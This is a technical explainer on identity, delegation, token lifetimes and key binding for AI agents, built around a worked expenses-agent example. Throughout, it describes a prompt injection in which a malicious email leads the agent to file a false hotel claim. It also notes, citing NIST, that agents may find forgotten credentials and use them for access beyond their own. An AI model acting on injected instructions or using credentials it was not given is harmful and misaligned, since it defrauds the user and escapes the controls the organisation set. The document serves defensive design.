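| DID with verifiable credentials | The sender controls a key, and an issuer vouches for it | The identifier can last years, and issuers set the rest | High, as few business services accept them | Organisations with no common issuer |

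A company can combine several of these. Ana's agent can authenticate to the OAuth issuer with its SPIRE credential and receive an ordinary access token, so the finance service doesn't need to support SPIRE.

The proof an agent needs to give depends on the harm it could do. The Coalition for Secure AI puts capable agents that handle financial operations in its strictest class, which calls for short-lived identities and continuous checks. Its example, an agent that reads invoices and triggers small payments, is much like Ana's.

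### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIRE consists of a central server and a small program on each machine. The project calls that program an agent, but we call it a helper here because it has no language model. For Ana's expenses agent, the process works roughly as follows.

1. An administrator registers a rule on the server. It might assign the name `spiffe://example.com/expenses-agent` to any program that starts from the approved software image, under the right service account, on the machines for finance applications.
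2. When one of these machines starts, its helper proves to the server which machine it is on. In a cloud, it can send an identity document with the cloud provider's signature. On the company's own hardware, it can use a key in a security chip. This step is node attestation.
3. The server checks the evidence, gives the helper a credential for its own use and sends it the rules for that machine.
4. The helper creates a key pair for the expenses agent. The server signs a certificate that ties the public key to the agent's name.
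5. The expenses agent's program starts and requests its identity from the helper over a local connection. It doesn't present a password, so the developers have no first secret to hide in its code.
6. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection. It looks up that process's software image and service account on the platform that runs it. This is workload attestation.
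7. If the details match the rule, the helper hands over the certificate, the private key and the public keys needed to check other workloads. Otherwise the program gets no identity.
8. The helper obtains a new certificate well before the old one expires.

The certificate's short lifetime makes an agent simpler to remove. If the administrator deletes the rule, the agent gets no further certificates, and its last one soon expires. Kasselman and colleagues regard each renewal as a new chance to check the software and its surroundings. A company can refuse to renew the identity of a copy that no longer meets its requirements, even if nobody has stolen its credentials.

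In a normal SPIRE setup, a hundred copies of the agent that match the same rule receive the same name. To tell them apart, the company can add an instance identifier to the log or register a separate name for each copy.

### What attestation proves

The Coalition for Secure AI defines attestation as cryptographic proof of what a piece of software is and where it runs. The strength of that proof depends on who gathers the evidence. In the steps above, the helper relies on the operating system for this evidence, so an intruder with full control of the machine can probably obtain every identity registered for that machine.

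A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's administrator, offers stronger evidence. In the Coalition's version, this area runs the agent's code and creates a key pair. The processor then produces a signed "quote" that ties the key to a measurement of the loaded code. An attestation service checks the quote and issues a short-lived credential, and receiving services verify the result before granting access. If someone changes the code, the measurement changes too, and the agent should fail its next check.

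Attestation shows which software is running, but not how the model will behave. The email with the invented hotel stay arrives after the program has started and passed its check. The program stores the email as data and sends it to the model. The measured code doesn't change, so the attestation remains correct throughout the attack.

The evidence about the model may also be incomplete. The Coalition suggests a signed manifest with the model's identifier, version and provider, and a check that the loaded model matches it. The company can do this when it runs the model on its own machines. If the expenses agent calls a model at an outside provider, the company's attestation covers only the program that makes the call. The company then has to trust the provider to run the named version, unless the provider supplies its own attestation.

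### Registration, ownership and removal

Before an agent receives credentials, somebody should register it and accept responsibility for it. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a registry that records each agent's name, version, permitted runtime identities, status, risk class and owner, with contact details. The finance systems team should probably own Ana's agent, because the developer who built it may leave the company while the agent keeps running.

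The Coalition wants the build system to do most of this work. The build system signs the finished program, requests an identity that refers to the signed build, and supplies credentials when the program starts. Developers never put credentials in the software image, where anyone with a copy could find them.

The same paper lets a group of collaborating agents share a service account, although it also tells companies to eliminate shared accounts. For expenses, separate identities are safer. If five agents share an account and one files a false claim, the company again doesn't know which one filed it.

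Other services may also need a record of the agent. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard for creating, updating and removing such records automatically. Ana's company could register the expenses agent once, and the company's identity system would create an account for the agent at the finance service. When the company retires the agent, the same system disables that account. Booth and colleagues see SCIM as a possible way to manage agent identities, but note that it provides neither authentication nor authorization. The finance service can use a SCIM record to check which agents should exist, but it still needs a token to identify the one calling.

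An agent's signed tokens may still work until they expire, even after its record is removed, so the Coalition's checklist for retiring an agent also includes cancelling its tokens, erasing its private keys and withdrawing any authority it has passed on. The logs should remain, because someone may discover a false claim months later.

Ownership is harder to establish outside the company. Identity Digital (2026), a domain name company with a commercial interest in the idea, has proposed to the IETF that the domain name system should hold verifiable ownership records for agents. A supplier could then look up which organisation is responsible for an agent, even if the agent had changed platforms or credentials. A correct record would help the supplier find someone to complain to, but the supplier would still have to judge whether the agent was safe.

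### Personal computers and consumer agents

Many people run agents on their own computers, often under their normal user account. If Ana does this, the agent can open nearly everything she can, and the company's services may be unable to distinguish the agent from her. NIST adds that local agents are hard to include in a central registry and often keep long-lived credentials in ordinary files. Operating system checks also help less, because all of Ana's programs run under the same account. Malware on her laptop might be able to read the agent's files or control the agent directly.

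A company can reduce the problem by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer with limited access to files and commands. It can also give the agent a separate account and credential. Both take more work than installing an agent and clicking "allow", so if a company forbids local agents without offering a convenient alternative, employees will probably use them anyway without the company noticing.

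Consumer agents are harder still. Suppose Ana's personal agent books a holiday with the supplier. Her employer isn't involved, and the supplier doesn't control how she runs the agent. If she has shared her login, the supplier may be unable to tell the agent from Ana. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Dominic Forrest of iProov, a face verification company, who says that a passkey alone can't show whether a person or an agent authorised an action. iProov has released software that adds a live face check, which could confirm that Ana was present for an important approval but doesn't give her agent an identity.

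The FIDO (Fast Identity Online) Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity. In principle, Ana's agent could then prove that it is an agent and that it belongs to her, without using her own login. NIST says this work is still in its early phases, and expects people to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is easier.

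The Coalition for Secure AI describes two approaches for agents that a service has not encountered before. The agent can register in advance with a scheme such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, or it can present signed, short-lived credentials with every request and the service decides each time whether to trust them. The second approach suits the open web better, but only if services recognise the organisations that sign the credentials. Until they do, the Coalition recommends cautious defaults such as read-only access.

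More reliable identification also reduces privacy. If Ana's personal agent has one permanent name at every service, that name identifies Ana almost as well as her own would. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs all of this information, but companies that can link the agent's requests could piece it together. Using a different identifier for each service would make that harder. For many purposes, it would be enough to identify the agent software without identifying whose copy is calling.

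### Whether agents are a new class of actor

Specialists disagree about whether agents need new identity standards or can use the existing ones for workloads. According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo told FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference that NIST had heard from both sides and that the larger group favoured gradual change.

Kasselman and colleagues, whose draft the WIMSE group adopted, make the best case for existing standards. An agent is a running program that needs a name and a credential, and a service can check its signature in the same way whether fixed code or a language model chose the request. OAuth and SPIFFE already work at scale, and separate schemes for agents would duplicate effort and might not work together. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how this proposal came about, describes a stream of new agent identity schemes that reinvented token formats and even the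 basic idea of a workload identity. It argues that the necessary standards already exist and that the problem is an "assembly gap", meaning that they still need to be put together.

On the other side, AEGIS Labs (2026), which develops an identity framework for agents, argues that agents are a third class of actor alongside people and service accounts. An agent's purpose, unlike the payroll job's, changes with each request while its name stays the same, and responsibility lies with whoever delegated the work. So rules based on identity or role give it either too much access or too little to be useful. AEGIS Labs wants services to consider the purpose of each action as well. SpruceID adds that OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM don't fully support chains of delegation, checks without a connection to the issuer, or permissions that an agent can carry between organisations.

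Many companies want agents to be recognisable as agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that asked for distinct agent identities, and finds a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity services. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* mentions two government plans, Estonia's to assign digital identities to agents and China's for a unified framework. NIST wants every agent to have an identity separate from those of the people it works for, but acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet its goals, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

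The two sides disagree less than it seems, because much of the argument for a new class is about permissions. Existing workload identity can prove that the expenses agent sent a claim, but not that the claim fits what Ana asked for. Kasselman and colleagues explicitly exclude from their proposal the step of turning a plain-language request into a set of permissions. Adding a stated purpose to each request may help, but only if the purpose comes from a reliable source. If the model supplies it, an agent misled by a malicious email will describe the false hotel claim as ordinary expenses.

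For agents inside a company, the case for existing standards is therefore strong. The Coalition for Secure AI wants agents to have identities distinct from service accounts, but it still tells companies to extend their current identity systems rather than use separate ones for agents. The case for new standards is stronger on the open web. SPIRE needs an administrator who can register the agent and inspect the machine it runs on, and Ana's personal agent has no such administrator.

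## Delegating authority to an agent and down a chain of agents

With an identity of its own, the expenses agent can prove which program is calling, but it still has no right to file Ana's claim. That right is Ana's, and an issuer can put it in the agent's hands in two ways. In impersonation, the agent acts with a person's own credentials, so the service sees only the person. In delegation, the agent acts under its own identity with authority that someone else has granted, and the token records this. Here are the main claims of two tokens for the same act:

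```
Impersonation:
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com/",
  "scope": "expenses.submit",
  "exp": 1796116500
}

Delegation:
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com/",
  "scope": "expenses.submit",
  "exp": 1796116500,
  "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" }
}
```

Both tokens have Ana as the subject and permit expense claims until 09:15. Only the second has an "act" (actor) claim, which identifies the party now using her authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines this claim and describes an impersonator as indistinguishable from the person within the rights the token grants. An issuer can still limit an impersonation token's scope and lifetime, which makes it much safer than a shared password, but with either one the finance service's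 log doesn't show who acted.

The token that Ana's expenses agent received after her login already named the agent in its "client_id" claim. That claim can name only the program that requested the token, which is enough until the expenses agent brings in a second agent.

### Token exchange, step by step

Token exchange lets a program trade a token it has received for a new one that suits its next call. Suppose the expenses agent asks the supplier's booking agent for the missing hotel invoice, and the booking agent has to get it from the supplier's invoice service. To keep the example simple, the supplier accepts tokens from the issuer at Ana's company. (A supplier with its own issuer would need a further exchange.)

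1. The expenses agent calls the booking agent and attaches a token with Ana as the subject.
2. The booking agent authenticates to the issuer with its own credential. It sends the token it has just received as the "subject token", which shows whose authority it wants to use, and a token about itself as the "actor token". It names the invoice service as the audience and requests the scope `invoices.read`.
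3. The issuer validates both tokens. If the subject token contains a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party that may act for Ana, the issuer can check that the booking agent is that party.
4. The issuer decides under its own policy whether to grant the request and what the new token should contain.
5. The issuer returns the new token with its type and, usually, its lifetime. If it granted a different scope from the one requested, it must include the actual scope in its reply.
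6. The booking agent calls the invoice service with the new token.

Under the standard, an issuer may skip the authentication in step 2, but then anyone with a copied token could trade it for others. The actor token is also optional, and in the standard's example without one, the issuer returns an impersonation token. An agent should request a separate token for each service, because if it lists two services and two scopes in one request, it is asking for both scopes at both services.

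The booking agent's new token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
  "aud": "https://invoices.supplier.example/",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796116200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor. The standard requires the invoice service to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can log the expenses agent's involvement but may not refuse the request because of it.

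Two individual proposals to the IETF try to make these histories more uniform. The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges, so *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, which differ, for example, in how much of the chain a service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make the "act" claim work the same way in every kind of OAuth token.

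### Permissions finer than a scope

The scope `expenses.submit` covers any claim for any amount. With an OAuth extension from Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a program can instead describe the permission it needs as structured data, such as a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. For Ana's trip, the data might be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
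  "type": "expense_claim",
  "locations": ["https://finance.example.com/"],
  "actions": ["submit"],
  "trip": "lisbon-2026-11",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "max_amount": "450.00"
}]
```

The finance service's developers decide which fields an "expense_claim" may have. The agent's program sends the data to the issuer, which asks Ana for her consent and then copies the data into the token. The finance service can then reject a claim for another trip or a larger sum. The issuer must refuse any request with an unknown type or field, so a misled model can't invent a permission.

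Ana approves a maximum because nobody knows the exact amount until the invoice arrives. That leaves some room for misuse, since a false claim of 412 euros for an extra night in Lisbon would fall within the maximum. The extension also takes work, because for each type of permission someone has to define the fields, design the text that Ana sees and program the service to enforce the limits.

### Attenuation over three hops

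Attenuation is the rule that each link in a chain may permit the next link no actions beyond those it was permitted itself, and for no longer. If *S*ₙ is the set of actions permitted at link *n* and *t*ₙ is when that permission expires, the next link must satisfy *S*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₙ and *t*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *t*ₙ.

At the supplier, Ana may read her bookings, change them and read her invoices. A chain that follows the rule could look like this:

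| Hop | Scope passed on | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to the expenses agent | `bookings.read invoices.read` | 09:15 |
| Expenses agent to the booking agent | `invoices.read` | 09:10 |
| Booking agent to the invoice service, which fetches the file from an archive | `invoices.read`, with authorization details that name one booking | 09:05 |

Ana doesn't pass on the right to change bookings, because the task doesn't require it. An intruder who takes over the invoice service at 09:04 has one minute to fetch one of Ana's invoices with this authority. But because the lifetimes are short, the expenses agent has to start the whole chain again if the supplier is slow to find the invoice.

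Plain token exchange enforces neither half of the rule. Suppose an attacker controls the booking agent. At 09:09 the attacker takes the expenses agent's token, which is valid until 09:15, and exchanges it for this one:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
  "aud": "https://bookings.supplier.example/",
  "scope": "invoices.read bookings.change",
  "exp": 1796119740,
  "act": {
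    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" }
  }
}
```

Until 10:09, the attacker can now change Ana's bookings, which she never allowed either agent to do. A careful issuer would refuse this exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism, that a program can request and receive a wider scope than an earlier link in the chain held. The standard's own example of delegation breaks the rule on lifetimes, because the new token expires 3,550 seconds, almost an hour, after the token it came from.

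The supplier's booking service can't detect the problem from the token, because the signature is valid and the list of actors is accurate. An "act" claim can contain only information about an actor's identity, so the list shows who held Ana's authority but not how much of it each actor had. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing the authority passed down it.

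An issuer that wants to enforce the rule can easily compare two expiry times, but comparing permissions is harder. "Write" includes the right to read at some services but not at others, so software that only looks for the same word may wrongly refuse an agent that holds "write" and requests "read". Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for deciding which of two detailed requests is broader. *AI Identity* (2026) finds the same gap among receiving services, which have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes from different links in the chain. Within one company, the developers of each service can write the comparison for their own permissions, but different companies would first have to agree on one.

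Even perfect attenuation doesn't prevent an agent from combining its permissions in harmful ways. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email, and can therefore send confidential documents to an outsider. Ana's agent could do the same with her mail.

### Transaction Tokens

When the expenses agent files the claim, the finance service may pass it through several internal programs, such as a gateway, a policy checker, a ledger and a payment system. If each program forwards Ana's access token to the next, an intruder in any of them can use the token for other claims.

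Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a replacement for use inside a trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls. The gateway sends Ana's access token and the details of the claim to a central Transaction Token Service. The service issues a signed JWT that lasts a few minutes at most and contains Ana's identifier, a transaction number, the purpose and fixed details such as the amount, 412 euros. Each program checks the token and passes it on unchanged. If the payment system takes the amount from the token, an intruder in the policy checker can't change it to 4,120 euros.

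Transaction Tokens enforce attenuation of scope, but not of lifetime. The central service must not grant more scope than the original token had, and it must refuse the request if it can't determine that scope. The new token's lifetime may exceed the original's. This exception is reasonable for a payment that starts seconds before Ana's token expires, since the new token is tied to a single transaction and expires soon.

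A company has to run exactly one such service for each trust domain and adapt its internal programs to check and forward the tokens. A copied token works until it expires unless programs remember the transaction numbers they have seen, which is difficult if many copies of a program run without shared memory. The tokens are also invalid outside the trust domain, so they can't accompany the agent's request to the supplier.

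By August 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that identifies the agent in an "act" claim and the person or program it works for in "sub". Ana's company would probably want this extension, because without it the payment system's log might not show that an agent filed the claim.

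### Macaroons and Biscuit

With some credentials, the holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, counts the lack of this ability among OAuth's main limitations. (It also faults token exchange for keeping no record of the original chain, which overlooks the nested "act" claims.)

The oldest of these formats is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses a message authentication code (MAC) instead of a signature. The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives the expenses agent an identifier and the value *s*₀ = MAC(*K*, identifier). To restrict the macaroon to invoices, the expenses agent computes *s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, "invoices only"). It then passes the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀, to the booking agent. The booking agent can add "until 09:05" in the same way, using *s*₁ as the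 secret, but it can't remove "invoices only" without *s*₀. Adding "until 10:09" later would not extend the deadline, because the service enforces every restriction on the list.

To check the macaroon, the service starts from *K* and recomputes each value in turn. It therefore needs *K*, a shared secret that would also let it forge credentials. Ana's company would be unlikely to want to give the supplier such a key. *AIP* describes macaroons as suitable for simple cases in one trust domain where all the checking services are trusted.

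Biscuit solves this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the token's first block, which includes a new public key. The holder receives the matching private key and uses it to sign the next block, which includes another new public key, and so on. Any service can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key. Biscuit expresses its restrictions as rules in Datalog, a logic language. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a competing design and objects that Biscuit requires every checking service to run a Datalog engine. Each of its tokens contains a set of permitted actions, and the service only has to verify the signatures and intersect the sets. This is simpler but probably can't express as many conditions.

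| Format | Central service needed for a narrower credential | Protection against widening | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged token | Yes | Only the issuer's policy | A call to the issuer at each hop |
| Transaction Token | Yes | Scope can't grow, lifetime can | Useless outside one trust domain |
| Macaroon | No | Earlier restrictions always apply | Services that check it can also forge it |
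| Biscuit | No | Earlier restrictions always apply | A rule engine at every service, and one more signature per hop |

The extra signatures will matter more with post-quantum schemes, whose signatures are much larger. Macaroons and Biscuit also share the weakness that the issuer doesn't learn who has received a restricted copy.

### Proposals for agents from 2025

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OpenID Connect, the standard that adds login to OAuth. Ana logs in to her identity provider, registers the expenses agent there and signs a "delegation token". This token refers to her ordinary identity token and to a new token that describes the agent, for example by including their hashes. The delegation token also lists what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service that trusts the provider can verify all three tokens.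 In ordinary OAuth, the issuer signs the record of Ana's consent. Her own signature would be stronger evidence, but she would need a signing key and a safe place to keep it.

The paper also considers how to turn Ana's wishes into permissions. It separates limits on tasks, such as drafting a report, from limits on resources, such as a folder or database. South and colleagues recommend enforcing the resource limits with machine-readable rules, because those still hold when someone has tricked the model. In their example, a user writes that the agent may use a project's folders but not the financial ones. A language model converts this into a formal policy, which the user reviews. The reliability of that conversion matters a lot, because a user who couldn't write the policy may not notice a mistake in it, but the paper leaves this question to later work.

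*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) ties each token to a particular agent and to one step of an approved workflow. A library in the agent's program computes a checksum of the agent's prompt template, tools and configuration. The issuer compares this checksum with the one on record and checks that the requested step belongs to a registered workflow. If both checks pass, it issues an "intent token" that contains the step and the chain of agents behind the request. Each agent also signs its calls with its own key, so another agent in the same program can't use its token.

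Goswami built a test system in which four agents find and patch vulnerable software, and listed twelve threats to it, including replayed tokens, inflated scopes and prompt injection. Goswami reports a 100% success rate in blocking the threats, with less than 2 milliseconds of overhead (less than one, according to the abstract), but doesn't break the results down by threat and defers the full evaluation to a later article.

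The design would probably help against an agent that requests a token for a step it has no part in. It would help Ana less because, as with attestation, the email about the invented hotel stay leaves the checksum unchanged, and submitting a claim is an approved step. Goswami acknowledges that the library has difficulty distinguishing injected instructions from the normal data that fills a template, and that its handling of this still needs testing in a range of real situations. The company would also have to re-register the agent after every change to its prompt.

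### Proposals from 2026

Much of the 2026 work tries to make the chain itself verifiable. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a chain as valid if it starts with a human user, the recipient of each token is the sender of the next, and each token contains a hash of the one before. If an attacker replaced the expenses agent's token, the hash in the booking agent's token would no longer match. These conditions establish that the chain is unbroken, but comparing permissions is a separate check.

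*AgentCap* (2026) sets out such a check in detail. Each agent signs the narrower token it gives to the next. The checking service works backwards from the last token. At every hop it verifies the signature, compares the permissions with a saved copy of the previous link's limits, and checks whether anyone has revoked the link. It treats a token that exceeds those limits as malformed, so no policy setting can let it through. Rules also determine which types of agent may delegate to which others and how long the chain may be. The company could, for example, let expenses agents delegate to booking agents and forbid booking agents to delegate further.

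*HDP* (2026), short for Human Delegation Provenance, proposes a smaller change. It records the whole delegation history, from the person's authorization through every agent, in one token that each agent can extend and any service can check offline. Services would still use ordinary access tokens to decide on access, so a company could keep token exchange and add HDP to it.

Attenuation limits what each subagent can do, but not what they can do in total. Suppose the expenses agent may spend 450 euros and starts three subagents, each with a limit of 450 euros. No subagent has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend 1,350 euros. *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this with a central record. Before an agent can act, the system reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, then issues a single-use credential. An offline credential can't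 enforce the overall limit, because one subagent's token contains no information about what the others have spent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the proposals largely agree that a system should preserve the chain, narrow the scope at each hop, tie authority to a task and leave evidence for an audit. It cautions that this agreement rests on a few early papers. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace a request back to the person. For now, Ana's company would do better to keep its chains short and use token exchange with an issuer that refuses any increase in scope or lifetime.

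### Revoking one link during a task

Suppose the company learns at 09:06 that an attacker controls the booking agent, and wants to cut off that agent but let the expenses agent continue. Under the token exchange standard, an exchange is a single event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the expenses agent's token may leave the booking agent's token valid. An issuer can pass cancellations down the chain, but Jones and colleagues leave this to each implementation. With a macaroon or Biscuit, the issuer may not know that the booking agent has a copy. Unless the restricted copy has its own identifier that services check, the company can only cancel the original, which stops both agents.

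*AgentCap* handles this case better because the service checks every link for revocation. The company can cancel the booking agent's link, which also invalidates everything that depends on it, while the expenses agent's own token still works. However, the service needs current information about every link, so it loses much of the advantage of offline checks. If it can't reach the revocation records, it must either refuse legitimate requests or risk accepting a cancelled link.

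In practice, short token lifetimes limit the damage more reliably than revocation. The booking agent's token expires at 09:10, four minutes after the discovery. Neither revocation nor expiry repairs a half-finished task, though. If the booking agent has had the hotel cancel a faulty invoice but hasn't yet obtained the corrected one, Ana has no invoice.

### Proving that Ana meant this claim

Even if every delegation in the chain is valid, the finance service can confirm only that Ana authorized the expenses agent to file claims for the Lisbon trip, not that she wanted this particular claim for 412 euros at this hotel.

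More specific approvals help. Rosomakho et al. (2026) propose letting a service answer a request with a challenge that describes the operation. The agent's program takes the challenge to the issuer, which obtains any approval it needs and issues a token for that operation only. Ana would see the hotel and the amount after the invoice arrived, so she could recognise a stay that never happened. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol similarly uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorization to the contents of a transaction. If an agent changed the amount afterwards, the hash would no longer match.

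This evidence is only as reliable as Ana's review of each request. South and colleagues warn that people who face frequent prompts start to approve them without reviewing them properly. If Ana has to confirm every taxi receipt, the agent also saves her little time.

The alternative is to record her intention once, at the start. *SentinelAgent* puts a description of the intention in each token, both as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. But Ana's request, "please file my expenses for Lisbon", doesn't mention the hotel, the number of nights or the amount, so a false claim for an extra night matches it about as well as a true one. The survey describes this problem as unsettled because nobody has yet found a way to describe a task that is precise enough for software to enforce and clear enough for users to understand.

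## Issuing, storing and revoking tokens and keys

A short token lifetime, like the booking agent's, limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, even if no one notices the theft. It is also one of the few protections a company can usually change with a single setting.

### How long a token should last

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend in their draft of IR 8587 that identity and access tokens last at most one hour, and less for riskier services. NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the final version on 15 September 2026 (NIST, 2026). The final version keeps the one-hour limit, according to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026).

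Suppose a thief copies a token at a random moment during its lifetime *L*. On average, half the lifetime remains, so at *r* calls per second the thief can make about *rL*/2 calls before the token expires.

| Token lifetime | Average time left | Calls at ten a second | Chance that a three-minute export finishes | Tokens issued per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 18,000 | 95% | 1 |
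| 15 minutes (Ana's token) | 7.5 minutes | 4,500 | 80% | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 150 seconds | 1,500 | 40% | 12 |

Three minutes is roughly how long the final export from Cloudflare's Salesforce system took. A five-minute token would often have expired before the end.

Five-minute tokens have to be issued twelve times as often as one-hour tokens. If 300 copies of the expenses agent each need separate tokens for the mail service, the supplier and the finance service, the issuer issues 10,800 tokens an hour instead of 900. That is only three a second, which most issuers can probably handle. The bigger drawback is that the agents depend more on the issuer. If it fails, every five-minute token expires within five minutes, while about half of the one-hour tokens still work after half an hour.

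The calculation assumes that the thief gets only one token. An intruder who can keep reading a log file gets each new token the program writes to it, so a shorter lifetime hardly helps until someone fixes the leak. According to Mascellino, the final guidance forbids writing tokens to logs.

The number of calls also matters more for some tokens than for others, because copying Ana's mailbox takes many calls while filing a false claim takes one. For high-risk applications, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest considering single-use tokens. They also let organisations adjust a token's lifetime according to their other protections, such as revoking tokens, recognising registered devices or demanding proof from the sender.

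### Tying a token to a key with DPoP

A thief cannot use a sender-constrained token without the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a way to sender-constrain tokens with ordinary web requests.

1. The agent's program creates a key pair. The private half is the agent key.
2. The program requests an access token from the issuer and attaches a proof, which is a small JWT that contains the public key. The program signs this proof with the agent key.
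3. The issuer checks the proof and puts a hash of the public key in the access token.
4. For every call to the finance service, the program signs a new proof and sends it along with the token.
5. The finance service tests the proof's signature with the public key inside the proof. It then confirms that this key matches the hash in the token, and that the proof is recent and belongs to this token and this request.

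The match in step 5 is essential because a thief could easily create another key pair and sign a proof with it, but couldn't change the hash in the token without invalidating the issuer's signature.

This is the proof for a claim that the agent submits at 09:07, with the long values left out:

```
Header:
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..." }
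}

Claims:
{
  "jti": "e91b7c52d04fa6831c5e9b27",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://finance.example.com/claims",
  "iat": 1796116020,
  "ath": "..."
}
```

The "htm" and "htu" claims hold the request's method and web address, and "ath" holds a hash of the access token. If an intruder finds both the token and this proof in a log, the proof won't work at any other address. At the same address, the finance service can reject the proof if it is too old or if its "jti" identifier has already been used.

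The proof doesn't cover the request body, which contains the amount of the claim. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to protect the body in transit. They also describe an attack in which malicious code inside the client signs proofs with future timestamps and sends them to a thief for later use. A service can prevent this by supplying an unpredictable value, called a nonce, that the next proof must contain.

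### Tying a token to a certificate

A program that already uses mutual TLS has a key and a certificate, so it doesn't need separate proofs. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) ties the token to that certificate instead.

1. The agent's program opens a mutual TLS connection to the issuer, presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
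2. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate in the access token.
3. The program opens a mutual TLS connection to the finance service with the same certificate and sends the token over it.
4. The finance service hashes the certificate from the connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must reject the request.

The finance service has to decide in advance where to require a certificate, because the connection is set up before the token arrives. A common solution is a separate web address for callers with certificates.

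Mutual TLS also ties an access token to one certificate. SPIRE replaces an agent's one-hour certificates before they expire, and the agent needs new access tokens each time. With DPoP, the agent can keep its key and tokens when its certificate changes. DPoP also works through the proxies that terminate TLS connections, so it is probably the better choice for calls to the supplier. Mutual TLS suits calls within the company, where the agents already have certificates from SPIRE.

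### What a copied token can no longer do

Either method would stop the intruder who reads Ana's finance token in a log and tries to use it from another computer, as well as a dishonest supplier that receives a token from the agent and forwards it to a different service. An audience check should also stop the supplier, but Fett and colleagues consider audience restrictions too cumbersome for many deployments and sender constraint the more robust defence.

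Neither method helps when the agent itself misuses a token, because the program uses the right key even when it makes a false hotel claim. An attacker who can run code inside the program can also use the key without copying it. Fett and colleagues say there is most likely no feasible defence against this in a web browser, apart from keeping the malicious code out, and they exclude this attack from those DPoP aims to prevent.

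DPoP also gives no protection if the thief copies the key along with the token. It would probably have made little difference if Salesloft had stored agent keys next to the tokens that thieves took from Drift's cloud environment. If the keys had been in hardware that doesn't release them, the thieves would have had to stay inside Drift's environment to send requests, giving Salesloft more chances to notice them.

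### A broker that holds the agent's keys

In the design by Kasselman and colleagues, the agent's program holds the credentials and never shows them to the model. That separation is weak if the agent has a tool for reading files or running commands, because the model can propose opening the file that contains the key. NIST warns that an agent may also find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. This can happen without an attacker, since an agent that can't get the hotel invoice with its own token may try another one it has found.

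A safer arrangement is a credential broker, a separate program that holds the tokens and keys and makes the calls on the agent's behalf. When Ana's agent files a claim, the broker could work like this:

1. The model proposes the claim, and the agent's program sends it to the broker without any credential.
2. The broker finds out from the operating system which program is calling, as SPIRE's helper does.
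3. It checks that the expenses agent may use this token for this kind of request.
4. It attaches the access token, signs the DPoP proof and sends the request to the finance service.
5. It removes any tokens from the reply and returns the rest to the agent's program.

The agent can't reveal a key it never receives. Keeping the API key from the agent would have stopped the attacker at METR from stealing it, although they could still have run up costs through the exposed dashboard.

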